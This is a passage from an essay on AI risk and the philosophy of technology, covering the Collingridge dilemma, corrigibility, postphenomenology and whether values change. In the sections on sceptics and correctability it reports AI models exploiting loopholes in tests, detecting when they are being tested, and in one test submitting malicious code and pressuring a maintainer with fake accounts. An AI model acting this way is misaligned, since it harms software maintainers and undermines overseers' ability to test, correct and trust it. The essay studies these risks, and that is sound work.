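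Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced systems. The question was about policy, so the answers alone don't show that researchers have raised their estimates of extinction risk. But they make it hard to argue that only a few campaigners are uneasy.

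### The sceptics' premises in late 2026

Salvaggio argued in October 2025 that the evidence for progress towards human-level AI was flimsy. He thought many apparent improvements were tricks of interface design or more fluent language that users mistook for better reasoning. This explanation cannot account for METR's results of November 2026. METR scores models on whether they complete tasks, such as writing a program that runs, so more fluent language alone would not raise their scores. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubled nearly five times in twenty months, and METR put the current pace at one doubling every 3.6 months.

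Thorstad's argument about slowing hardware has also become less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it compute for longer before it answers. Progress can therefore continue even if chips improve more slowly. But Thorstad mainly argued against the prediction that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice, and no measurements so far test that prediction.

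Other sceptical premises have held up better. A system that fails at METR's longest tasks half the time is hardly robust. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues called AI systems' abilities "jagged" because leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. That majority may still be right, since developers have not relied on scale alone.

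Sceptics can also no longer call it purely hypothetical that an AI system would act against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests that developers set them. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and the institute said that no harm resulted.

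Such incidents do not show that a model could stay out of control once people were determined to stop it, so they leave open whether countermeasures will keep pace with the danger, as LeCun assumes. But safety testing is one of the main countermeasures, and Bengio and colleagues found that it had become less reliable because more models could detect when they were being tested.

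## The Collingridge dilemma: too early to know, too late to change

A government that waits for better safety tests before restricting AI may find that hospitals, banks and armies already depend on it. If the government acts now, it may restrict the wrong thing. David Collingridge, a British STS scholar active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He began by asking whether people can control their technology and "get it to do what we want" (quoted in *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology*, 2019). AI alignment researchers ask almost the same question.

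### The car in 1908

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that to avoid the harm a technology does, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harm is easy to see, but the car is very hard to change. Collingridge called the first situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the second the "control horn".

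Technologies become hard to change because they come to depend on one another, which Collingridge called entrenchment. A country that wants to replace petrol cars also has to deal with filling stations, repair shops and suburbs reachable only by road.

Forecasts can speed this up. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners assume generous growth in demand for electricity because running short looks like the worst possible mistake. They build large power stations, consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and demand grows as forecast. The forecast is performative in the STS sense. An AI company that builds data centres for the demand it predicts could start a similar circle.

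*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) objects that Collingridge identified a problem of timing without explaining why people know so little. It argues that the knowledge needed to act is often scattered among many people, so no one person has enough of it. With AI, a developer might have the test results while a hospital sees the mistakes. Where this is the cause, people can learn more by sharing what they know, without waiting for the harm to become obvious.

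### Decisions that are cheap to correct

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on regulation, points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He largely gave up on prediction and looked for ways to keep later changes easy. He advised making "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct at little expense. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. Someone also has to keep looking for mistakes after the decision, which Collingridge called monitoring.

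In practice, this favours many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs over high ones. Collingridge studied prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of inflexibility. Large units may be cheaper to run if all goes well, but they make mistakes expensive. Training an advanced AI model also takes much capital and specialised equipment, so its developer has a reason to keep using the model even after problems appear.

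Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. A city that keeps its trams running in case cars turn out badly has to pay for both systems.

### Popper and decision theory

The Collingridge dilemma is an STS concept, but it does not come from continental philosophy. Collingridge drew mainly on the philosopher of science Karl Popper, a fallibilist who held that any belief may turn out to be wrong and that science advances by finding its errors. Collingridge applied this to decisions about new technology. He argued that since nobody can prove in advance that such a decision is right, people should choose one that they can easily correct if it is wrong.

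He also drew on decision theory, which distinguishes between decisions under risk, where people can give each outcome a probability, and decisions under ignorance, where they can't. Collingridge thought that people decide about new technologies under ignorance, so he rejected the Bayesian method of estimating probabilities and choosing the option with the best average result. His preference for small steps owed much to the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that governments avoid the worst mistakes when the people affected keep adjusting to one another.

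The concept therefore has no continental content to lose, although Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek later answered the dilemma by drawing on the continental tradition. Collingridge shared Ellul's worry that technologies escape control, but he attributed the loss of control to costs and institutions that people could change, whereas Ellul attributed it to a logic that subordinates human purposes to its own.

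### What flexibility is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when Collingridge's remedy works. Suppose a government can control a new technology now at a cost of 10. If it waits, there is a 0.2 probability that the technology will prove harmful and the government will have to control it later at a cost of 60. Waiting costs 12 on average (0.2 × 60). Designers could instead spend 3 now to make the technology easier to change, which would cut the cost of late control to 20. The average cost would then be 7 (3 + 0.2 × 20), making flexibility the cheapest choice.

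If late control is impossible and the harm would cause a loss of 1,000, the average loss from waiting is 200. The flexible design doesn't help, because nobody can use its flexibility once the harm has happened.

| | Average cost if late control is possible | Average cost if it is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Control early | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 12 | 200 |
| Pay for a flexible design | 7 | 203 |

In the first case, the government does not need a precise probability of harm, because the flexible design is cheapest at any probability between 7.5 and 35 percent. In the second case, early control is worth its cost at any probability above 1 percent. Collingridge's advice therefore suits ordinary technologies, whose mistakes are expensive but reversible, and fails where the first error cannot be undone.

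Some technologies fall in between. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) gives the example of large quantum computers, which could break the encryption that protects today's communications. People can prepare by changing their encryption, but adapting afterwards would not fully remove the danger.

The example uses probabilities, which Collingridge thought nobody has at this stage, and Croy considers this the basic weakness of Collingridge's argument. If flexibility costs money, people have to decide how much to spend on it, and they can't do so without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. The mistakes might also be rare or trivial, and when a goal is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route can be reasonable.

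Croy's own, more modest advice is to develop several alternatives while little is known and to make sure that some of them are easy to correct. Predictions improve by degrees. For example, it was much easier to foresee the effects of the electric car in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908.

The same objection applies to the argument for early control. A person who puts the probability of disaster below 1 percent would rather wait, even in the second case. The loss from early control of AI could also be far greater than 10 if it delayed useful medicines. The example shows that irreversible harm justifies precautions at much lower probabilities, but not how probable the harm is.

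### Collingridge as a theorist of power

Most people who cite Collingridge mention only the dilemma, and Genus and Stirling complain that few engage with his arguments. They argue that he was at least as interested in who controls technology as in when it can be controlled. In their reading, people often fail to correct a technology because those who benefit from it do not want it changed.

They find several obstacles of this kind in his work. Competition between firms or countries narrows the options, because everyone tries to improve the same technology instead of looking for another. Supporters of an established technology shield it from criticism. Experts, who are usually paid by large organisations and governments, tend to be too optimistic and to neglect the human side of a technology.

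Collingridge thought that ordinary administrative rules make expert bias hard to detect. One interest group can afford more experts than another, secrecy keeps important facts from critics, and a few people may dominate a field. Genus and Stirling call the last problem the "Kehoe problem", after Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. People had been warned about lead, but they relied too heavily on one scientist's view of how serious the danger was.

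This fits AI fairly well, since developers do much of the testing on their own models and can keep the results secret. If Genus and Stirling are right, better forecasts would not be enough. Governments would also need to fund independent tests, and the people affected would need some power to stop a project. Collingridge wanted decisions to involve groups that share power and can each veto the outcome.

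Genus and Stirling conclude that the most responsible way to govern innovation is through democracy. This goes further than Collingridge did, and they acknowledge that he never said how to identify the people affected or how to give them real influence. They also recognise that problems such as climate change require large and urgent action, which is hard to combine with Collingridge's preference for small steps. AI safety researchers who want an international halt to AI development face the same difficulty, because a global treaty is neither small nor easily corrected.

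### Who cites Collingridge

Some writers on AI safety and governance cite Collingridge directly, though often briefly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, explains the dilemma in a note marked optional. People also use it to support opposite policies. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* cites it in favour of early regulation that governments can revise as they learn, while a blog post, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), cites it against people who want to regulate AI "early and often". Both uses are understandable, since the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects is a reason not to act early, and the difficulty of controlling it later is a reason not to wait.

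Collingridge had more influence on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy that took shape in Britain and the European Union in the 2010s. Its supporters ask researchers to think ahead about consequences, involve the public, question their own assumptions and be ready to change course. Genus and Stirling list many works in this field that cite the dilemma, and see the call to be ready to change course as drawing on Collingridge's idea of corrigibility.

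The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) was drafted by an OpenAI model and edited by the initiative's director. It concludes that such methods would not be enough on their own to cope with very fast progress in AI, because they assume that people have time to deliberate and that developers are open about their work. Collingridge's remedy has the same weakness, since a correction that takes two years is quick for a power station but slow for a technology that changes every few months.

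Other policies resemble Collingridge's advice, though there is no clear sign that it inspired them. The supporters of the open letter of March 2023, for example, wanted a pause while people could still change course. But the letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive. Collingridge thought nobody could have such confidence about a new technology, and would have asked instead how quickly people could discover and correct a mistake.

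Gradual release is closer to his view. In 2019 OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2, then larger ones over the following nine months while it watched for misuse. The company could have stopped at any stage but could not have recalled versions people had already downloaded.

The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks also resemble his approach in that they help a company notice a danger sooner and make it harder to explain away. This works only if the tests are reliable and the company keeps its promise. Collingridge's account of dogmatic experts is a good reason to have someone outside the company run the tests.

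Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, come closest to Collingridge's remedy. They worry that progress in alignment might make people think AI systems are safer than they are. Among other things, they advise governments and funders to keep the ability to change a system or stop using it if evidence of serious alignment problems appears. But anyone who thinks carefully about uncertain decisions might reach the same conclusion without having read Collingridge.

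### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technology development is a more ambitious answer to the problem of timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Differential technological development*, describes it as a strategy to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

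In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to make the idea useful to a wider group of researchers and policymakers. One of them, Allan Dafoe, had earlier written about technological determinism. In a post announcing the paper, the team distinguished three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies modify a dangerous technology to make it less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing its source, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. Substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal, provide similar benefits with less risk.

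The strategy responds to both horns of the dilemma. Governments that cannot remove an entrenched technology may still be able to develop a defence or a substitute, and according to the original abstract, the approach can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology. But the team says that people must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects. Collingridge thought they could not do this early on, while the team finds that it is sometimes possible.

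The team credits the concept to Bostrom, and none of its abstracts mentions Collingridge. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which is based partly on the same work, does cite him, for the point that people with an interest in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. This citation links Collingridge to research on existential risk, but it supports only one sentence about why bans often come too late, and the strategy does not depend on it.

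The paper moved closer to Collingridge's field over time. In 2022 the team called its idea a principle of responsible innovation, and by December 2023 it wrote in the abstract that the approach was no substitute for broader responsible innovation governance. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) published the work under a new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, in *Science and Public Policy*, where Collingridge's article on entrenchment had appeared in 1979. The abstracts give no reason for the changes, but they show researchers from the existential risk community presenting their work to innovation policy specialists.

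Collingridge preferred small units because an owner can replace them at little cost, but Sandberg's history of bans on technology suggests that small units owned by many people are hard for anyone else to remove. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight.

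The data centres that train advanced AI models are large and visible, so governments could monitor them. But a finished model is a file, and once its developer publishes it, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy. Collingridge's advice would favour letting many groups run their own models, to avoid dependence on a single supplier. If a government later found one of those models dangerous, however, it could not get all the copies back.

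### Two meanings of "corrigible"

AI safety researchers also use the word "corrigibility". In a 2015 paper with that title, Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, for instance by shutting it down or changing its goals. They thought this would be hard to achieve, since being shut down would hinder a system in pursuing almost any goal.

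There is no known documented link between the two uses. Paul Christiano wrote that he believed Eliezer Yudkowsky had introduced the concept for AI and that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had named it. "Corrigible" is an ordinary, though rare, English word meaning "correctable", so two groups could easily have chosen it separately.

Collingridge and alignment researchers also apply the term to different things. Collingridge calls a decision corrigible if people can reverse it quickly and cheaply, while alignment researchers use the word for how a system behaves when people try to change it. Suppose a hospital's AI system always obeys an order to shut down, but the hospital has dismissed the staff who used to do the system's work. The system is corrigible in the alignment sense, but the hospital's decision to rely on it is not corrigible in Collingridge's. The reverse might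 be true of a program on a single laptop that resists its user's commands, since the user could wipe the disk.

Collingridge did not consider systems that resist correction. In a later book, *Critical Decision Making* (1982), he imagined a controller who receives signals about a system's behavior and steers it through an unpredictable environment. He thought people could judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it would interact with its surroundings. But mistakes take longer to discover when an AI system hides them, and are harder to correct when it resists change. The flexibility of such a system depends partly on how it responds to the controller.

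Croy touched on this subject in 1996, when he compared educational software that made teaching decisions itself with software that gave teachers information and left the decisions to them. He thought that unless computers came to match or exceed human judgement, the second kind would be easier to correct, because teachers can adapt to new situations. But even a program with excellent judgement may become hard to remove if the teachers it replaced have left.

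### Whether people can correct AI's mistakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for correctability in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. Organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company will not give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so dangerous faults should appear while people can still fix them. They recommend resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

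This is close to Collingridge's advice to proceed in small steps and keep several options open. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI belongs in the first column of the numerical example's table.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives reasons to put it in the second. He accepts that dealing with problems as they arise has worked well so far. Asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change have been hard to deal with, but for each such case there are thousands of inventions whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He expects this to continue in the short term, but fears that superintelligent AI could help someone find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill almost everyone, leaving no chance to learn from the mistake.

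Nielsen's argument doesn't require an AI system to escape control. An obedient system could help a doomsday cult design a virus, and safeguards in the model may not prevent it. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made a published model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a dangerous virus.

The two sides are partly talking about different users of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how most organisations will adopt it, and they may well be right that hospitals and railways will be slow and careful. Nielsen is worried about the least careful user, because one would be enough to cause the harm he fears. Slow adoption elsewhere does not prevent that user from acting, though it gives other people more time to prepare.

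Past experience can't settle the argument either, because it includes only mistakes that humanity survived. It is still good evidence about ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, and these are probably most of the failures AI will cause.

The UK AI Security Institute's test offers more direct evidence about systems that misbehave on their own. People discovered the model's attack on a software project, and no harm resulted. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that faults will appear before they become disastrous. But a system that can tell when someone is testing it could behave reliably in unimportant tasks and fail only when it had something to gain.

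The two sides could still agree on some policies. Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that humanity can protect itself in other ways, for example by controlling the equipment that makes biological material and screening orders for dangerous sequences. These measures are the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want, and they would be useful even if AI never became superintelligent.

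People can also sometimes foresee a catastrophe better than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. Sandberg notes that in 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before anyone had used them in battle. More recently, biologists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, realised that immune systems might not recognise them. According to Nielsen, many of them publicly gave up the work. The danger of a microbe that immune systems cannot detect is easier to foresee than everything cars would do to cities, which nobody could have predicted in 1908. The biologists had also been working mainly out of curiosity, whereas AI companies expect to make a great deal of money. Sandberg found that restrictions tend to fail when people have strong incentives to ignore them.

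## Postphenomenology and the Dutch empirical turn

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks technologies also change the values people judge them by. He therefore doubts Collingridge's assumption that once people could see what a technology had done, they would know whether it was harmful. Verbeek works in postphenomenology, an approach founded by the American philosopher Don Ihde. Its central idea is technological mediation, the way a technology shapes what its users perceive, do and value. If Verbeek is right, the values that AI systems are supposed to respect may depend partly on those systems.

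### What Ihde kept and what he rejected

Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology in the early twentieth century, held that consciousness is always consciousness of something, in some particular way. For example, one person may see a dog as a pet and another as a threat. Husserl called this directedness intentionality. He wanted it to replace the picture of a mind shut in a box, looking at images of the world outside. Ihde (2003), in *Postphenomenology*, thinks Husserl rejected this picture but kept its vocabulary, such as "ego" and "subjectivity".

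Ihde replaced the subject with the body, following Maurice Merleau-Ponty, for whom people know the world by acting in it. From Foucault and feminist philosophers he added that bodies have a culture and a gender. Ihde's own contribution was to include technology. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens (2016), in *Phenomenology and the Empirical Turn*, explain this with his example of chopping wood. A skilled woodcutter attends to the log and hardly notices the axe, which has become part of how he experiences the log. Heidegger had described tools in a similar way in *Being and Time* (1927), and Ihde thinks that account is better than Heidegger's later work on technology.

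Ihde rejected Heidegger's later idea of Technology as one force with one essence. According to Ginev's (2011) review of Ihde's *Heidegger's Technologies*, Ihde had dedicated a book to Heidegger's memory in 1979 but came to regret it, partly because Heidegger's analysis gave the same result for every technology. Ihde's favourite counterexample is musical instruments, which do not turn the world into stock for further use. Ginev doubts that counterexamples can refute Heidegger, who was asking how modern people understand anything at all. This defence is fair, but it makes it hard to say what evidence could count against Heidegger.

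Ihde drew on American pragmatism, especially John Dewey's, to argue that what a technology is depends on how people use it rather than on an essence. He called technologies "multistable". Gold prospectors in New Guinea, for instance, left behind sardine cans, which local people wore as ornaments on their heads. Language models are an extreme case, since the same model can draft a letter, write malware or keep a lonely person company. Developers who test a model for the uses they have in mind will therefore miss some of the uses people find for it.

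### Ways of relating to a chatbot

Ihde distinguished four relations between people, technologies and the world, and Verbeek added four more. In their notation, an arrow points to what someone or something is directed at, and brackets usually group things that work as a unit.

| Relation | Notation | Familiar example | With a chatbot or an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Seeing through glasses | Someone writes to a colleague through a chatbot that translates, and thinks only about the colleague |
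| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | Reading a thermometer | Someone learns what a contract says from a chatbot's summary |
| Alterity | human → technology (world) | Operating a copying machine | Someone argues with a chatbot or confides in it |
| Background | human (technology / world) | An air conditioner that switches itself on and off | An agent sorts someone's email all day, unnoticed |
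| Cyborg (Verbeek) | (human / technology) → world | An implant | A paralysed person speaks through a brain implant that uses a language model |
| Composite (Verbeek) | human → (technology → world) | A telescope that detects radiation no eye can see | An agent finds a pattern in more papers than anyone could read |
| Immersion (Verbeek) | human ↔ technology / world | A hospital bed that detects when a patient falls out | An agent runs a house and responds to the people in it |
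| Augmentation (Verbeek) | (human – technology) → world and human → (technology – world) | Glasses that also display information | A model comments on whatever the wearer is looking at |

One task can involve several of these relations. A traveller tells an agent what she wants (alterity), relies on its report of the available flights (hermeneutic) and lets it buy the ticket. Ihde's account covers the purchase less well, because he thought of embodiment mainly as perceiving through a technology. Brey (2000) argued that people often also act through technologies. But an agent, unlike a woodcutter's axe, chooses how to carry out an instruction. The composite relation fits the purchase better, because its second arrow starts from the technology.

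The hermeneutic relation is the most useful for AI safety. Ihde's example is a Chandra satellite image of a pulsar. It looks like something a person could see from close by, but the satellite detected X-rays and computers turned the data into a picture, so a viewer has to know how it was made to read it. The same is true of a language model's explanation of its reasoning. The explanation reads like a person's account of their thoughts, but it may leave out what determined the answer. Safety researchers test for this by changing something in the question that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Ihde's example shows clearly why this test is necessary, although researchers did not need his work to devise it.

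The alterity relation has attracted attention since chatbots became common. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* argues that language models that can act as agents differ from earlier machines because their accommodating replies make it hard not to feel that someone is there. The journalist Benj Edwards calls this the "personhood trap". People felt something similar in 1966 with ELIZA, a very simple chat program. These accounts describe how a system seems to its users. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) instead examines the architecture of language models in detail to determine whether they are agents. Safety researchers need this second kind of inquiry too, since ELIZA could make people feel understood but could not have carried out a plan.

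Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025), in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, point out a difficulty for Ihde, who concentrated on material things. ChatGPT ran on the phones and computers people already had, and the new element was software that imitates the social habits of online conversation. One might add that a company can change how a chatbot behaves overnight for millions of people without changing their devices. A case study of a chatbot can therefore go out of date much faster than one of a telescope.

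The *Journal of Human-Technology Relations* has a collection on the subject, with an editorial by Mykhailov (2025). *The Writer In-Between* (Yaghoobian 2024), which is part of the collection, is about how language models affect writers' relations with their tools. Other scholars suggest that ChatGPT itself interprets the text it receives. That would be a large change to Ihde's scheme, in which only people interpret.

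### Two empirical turns

In 1997 the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis edited a book introducing six American philosophers of technology to Dutch readers, among them Ihde, Donna Haraway and Hubert Dreyfus. The English edition, *American Philosophy of Technology: The Empirical Turn*, appeared in 2001. The empirical turn was a shift away from asking what technology as a whole does to humanity and towards studying particular technologies. According to Brey (2017), in *Theorizing Technology and Its Role in Crime and Law Enforcement*, philosophers of technology became less pessimistic and less inclined to think that technology follows its own course. They also borrowed methods and ideas from STS, though the two fields remained largely separate.

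Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers used the same name for a different programme in *The Empirical Turn in the Philosophy of Technology* (2000). They wanted philosophers to study what engineers do and know. Their work belongs to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls analytic philosophy of technology, which examines the goals, concepts and methods of engineering. Kroes and Meijers later described artefacts as having a "dual nature". A screwdriver, for example, has a physical structure and a function, and the function depends on what people intend to do with it. Engineers must find a structure that will perform the function.

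This comes surprisingly close to the problem of alignment. Developers can say what they want an AI system to do, but they do not design its internal structure part by part. Training produces that structure, and they then have to find out whether it performs the intended function or only seems to in the cases they tested. Kroes and Meijers's question leads to this problem more directly than Ihde's relations do, and it does not draw on Husserl.

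Dreyfus had a more direct effect on AI research. From the 1960s he drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to argue that programs following explicit rules could not match human skill. Ihde, an admirer, considers him the most influential philosopher in computer design, and recalls that when Dreyfus declared something impossible at a conference, researchers would spend years trying to prove him wrong. Dreyfus's claims could be tested, because he said which things a particular kind of machine could not do. Machines have since done many of them, mostly by learning from examples instead of following the explicit rules he criticised.

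### Privacy and Google Glass

Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a camera and a tiny display. Google sold it to a limited group of testers from 2013 and stopped selling it to consumers in 2015. Verbeek thought such glasses could upset the boundary between public and private life, because a wearer might identify a stranger at a glance and look them up online without the stranger knowing.

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied online discussions about Google Glass to see what people meant by privacy. They found that people were working out new meanings of the word in response to the device. They conclude that the Collingridge dilemma is harder than it looks, because early on people do not know how a technology will change the values by which they will later judge it, and by the time they do, the technology is difficult to steer.

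Kudina and Verbeek also claim to have found a way to ease the dilemma. One existing method is to write scenarios about how a technology might change morality, which they consider too speculative. Another is to treat the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society and regulate it along the way, without trying to anticipate its effects. They propose studying how people's values change while a technology is still new, and making modest predictions from what people say.

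Online discussions provide cheap, early evidence, but their participants are not typical of the public. A new way of talking about privacy is also not necessarily a new value, since people may always have objected to strangers secretly recording them without needing to say so. Researchers would need to know what the same people thought beforehand to tell whether their values had changed. A regulator might not care, because an objection is worth knowing about either way.

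The method also helps with only half of the dilemma, because better knowledge of people's values does not make an established technology easier to remove. Google could withdraw Glass easily because few people owned one, whereas ChatGPT already had a mass audience two months after its release. Researchers who want to apply the method to AI agents would have to study the first testers and publish quickly.

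### Whether there are fixed values to align with

If technologies change people's values, there may be no fixed set of values for AI systems to align with. Suppose a woman rates writing her own letters to friends at 8 out of 10, and having an AI assistant write them at 5. After a year of using the assistant she is out of practice, and rates writing her own at 4 and leaving it to the assistant at 7. Switching to the assistant was a loss of 3 points by her original ratings but a gain of 3 by her new ones. Both sets of ratings are sincere, so asking her what she values will not settle whether the assistant has been good for her. A developer who trained the assistant to maximise her later ratings would also be rewarding it for making her dependent.

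One possible answer from safety researchers is that alignment concerns what developers or users intend, so a system can follow current instructions without a complete theory of human values. This works for booking a flight, but it works less well when the system has helped to form the intention.

A system could also keep learning what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines should remain uncertain about people's preferences and treat people's behaviour as evidence of them. This deals with values that change for reasons other than the system's influence, but a system that can influence people could still make its task easier by changing what they want. Developers would have to penalise that, and could look for it by comparing the preferences of people who use the system with those of similar people who do not.

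Verbeek would reply that there is no neutral starting point, because people's preferences have always depended partly on their tools. An assistant that never comments on a user's plans influences the user too. He does not conclude that all influences are equally good. Following Foucault's later work, he thinks people can examine and change the technologies that shape them, though only while those technologies are still shaping them. Developers need a rule for telling acceptable from unacceptable influence. For example, they might allow an assistant to offer reasons that a user can check, but not to flatter the user into agreement.

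Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an advanced AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. This would discount preferences people hold only because they are misinformed or in a hurry. But people reflect with the help of books, search engines and now chatbots, so two equally careful people might reach different conclusions because they used different tools.

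The argument from changing values is weaker when applied to the worst outcomes. Kudina and Verbeek found people redefining privacy, which is very different from ceasing to care about it. Hardly any change in values would make people welcome their extinction. People who expect their values to change also have a good reason not to build today's values permanently into a powerful system, and to make sure they can correct it later.

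If control is lost gradually, by contrast, people might come to prefer letting AI systems make most decisions for them, as the woman in the example came to prefer not writing letters. Humanity could then give up control with nearly everyone's approval, and a survey of users would reveal no problem.

### Users, systems and loss of control

Some philosophers of technology think the empirical turn made changes on this scale hard to see. Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, notes that Ihde once had three programmes, which studied how people relate to particular technologies, how those technologies fit into different cultures, and the overall shape of contemporary life. Ihde's followers have mostly pursued the first.

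Ritter objects that postphenomenologists usually begin with one person using one device, but technologies also affect people who don't use them. Someone who never flies still lives in a world where other continents are a day away. Devices belong to larger systems, so a study of one person's smartphone may say little about digital technology in general. Postphenomenologists also lack a clear rule for choosing which technologies to study. They often choose new ones, though these do not always change people's lives the most.

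Ritter also points out that no arrow runs from the technology to the human in the usual diagrams. Verbeek's immersion relation is an exception because it has a two-headed arrow, but it describes smart surroundings that respond to people. The diagrams would need a separate arrow for an AI system that deceived its overseers. The table has no place for two agents negotiating with each other without a person involved.

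Zwier and colleagues criticise postphenomenology more radically, arguing that by treating technologies as objects to analyse, it has already adopted the technological way of thinking that Heidegger wanted to question. This may be true, but it is hard to see what a safety researcher could do differently as a result. Ritter's criticism is more practical, because a researcher can respond to it by studying a larger system.

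Verbeek and those who want to halt the development of superintelligence also disagree about what ethics is for. Verbeek wants ethicists to "accompany" technologies, working with designers and users to improve them, instead of mainly deciding which ones to permit, though he accepts that there can be grounds for rejecting a technology. Those who want a halt are asking whether anyone should build superintelligence, and a method that begins with users cannot be applied before the technology has any.

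The method could still contribute to the study of loss of control if researchers treated overseers as users. The people who supervise AI systems know them largely through test scores, logs and warnings from other software, which is a hermeneutic relation. A researcher could observe what overseers notice in these displays and when overseers begin to approve an agent's requests without reading them. The researcher could also plant the same kinds of fault in an agent's work during an overseer's first week and again after six months. If overseers caught 90 percent of the faults at first and 50 percent later, they would be losing control in the passive sense that Uuk and colleagues describe, even though the agent had done nothing to cause it.

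Such a study could not show whether an AI system would exploit inattentive overseers. It would also miss the pressure on a company whose competitors have done away with overseers, because that pressure is not part of any single user's experience. Lemmens (2020) makes the broadest version of this complaint in *From Geocide to Geocare*. He argues that philosophers of technology lost interest in large-scale ideas after the empirical turn, and so failed to address what technology is doing to the planet.

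## Gaia, the Anthropocene and existential risk: two ways of thinking about catastrophe

Lemmens's complaint that philosophers of technology stopped thinking about the planet does not apply to everyone close to STS. Isabelle Stengers and Bruno Latour both wrote books about climate change as a catastrophe that would transform politics and science. Meanwhile, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord were developing the concept of existential risk. Both groups ask how people should act when their world might end, but they disagree about almost everything else, including whether the catastrophe is still to come.

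### The Earth as a power without intentions

The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has become one of the main forces changing the Earth. The chemist Paul Crutzen popularized the name from 2000. Geologists voted in 2024 against making it an official epoch, but the term remains common outside geology. Some critics think it implies that all of humanity is responsible for what only some people did. According to Public Seminar (2015), Donna Haraway and Jason Moore prefer "Capitalocene", which implies that capitalism is responsible.

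In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis named a hypothesis after Gaia, a Greek goddess of the Earth. Cayley, in *Gaia and the Path of the Earth*, sums it up as the claim that the Earth as a whole regulates itself. Organisms change the air, the oceans and the soil, and these changes affect which organisms thrive. Lovelock later used an imaginary planet called Daisyworld to show that this self-regulation doesn't require a purpose. Its black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while its white daisies reflect sunlight and cool it. As the sun grows brighter, white daisies spread and the temperature stays fairly steady. When the sun becomes too bright for them, they die and the temperature jumps.

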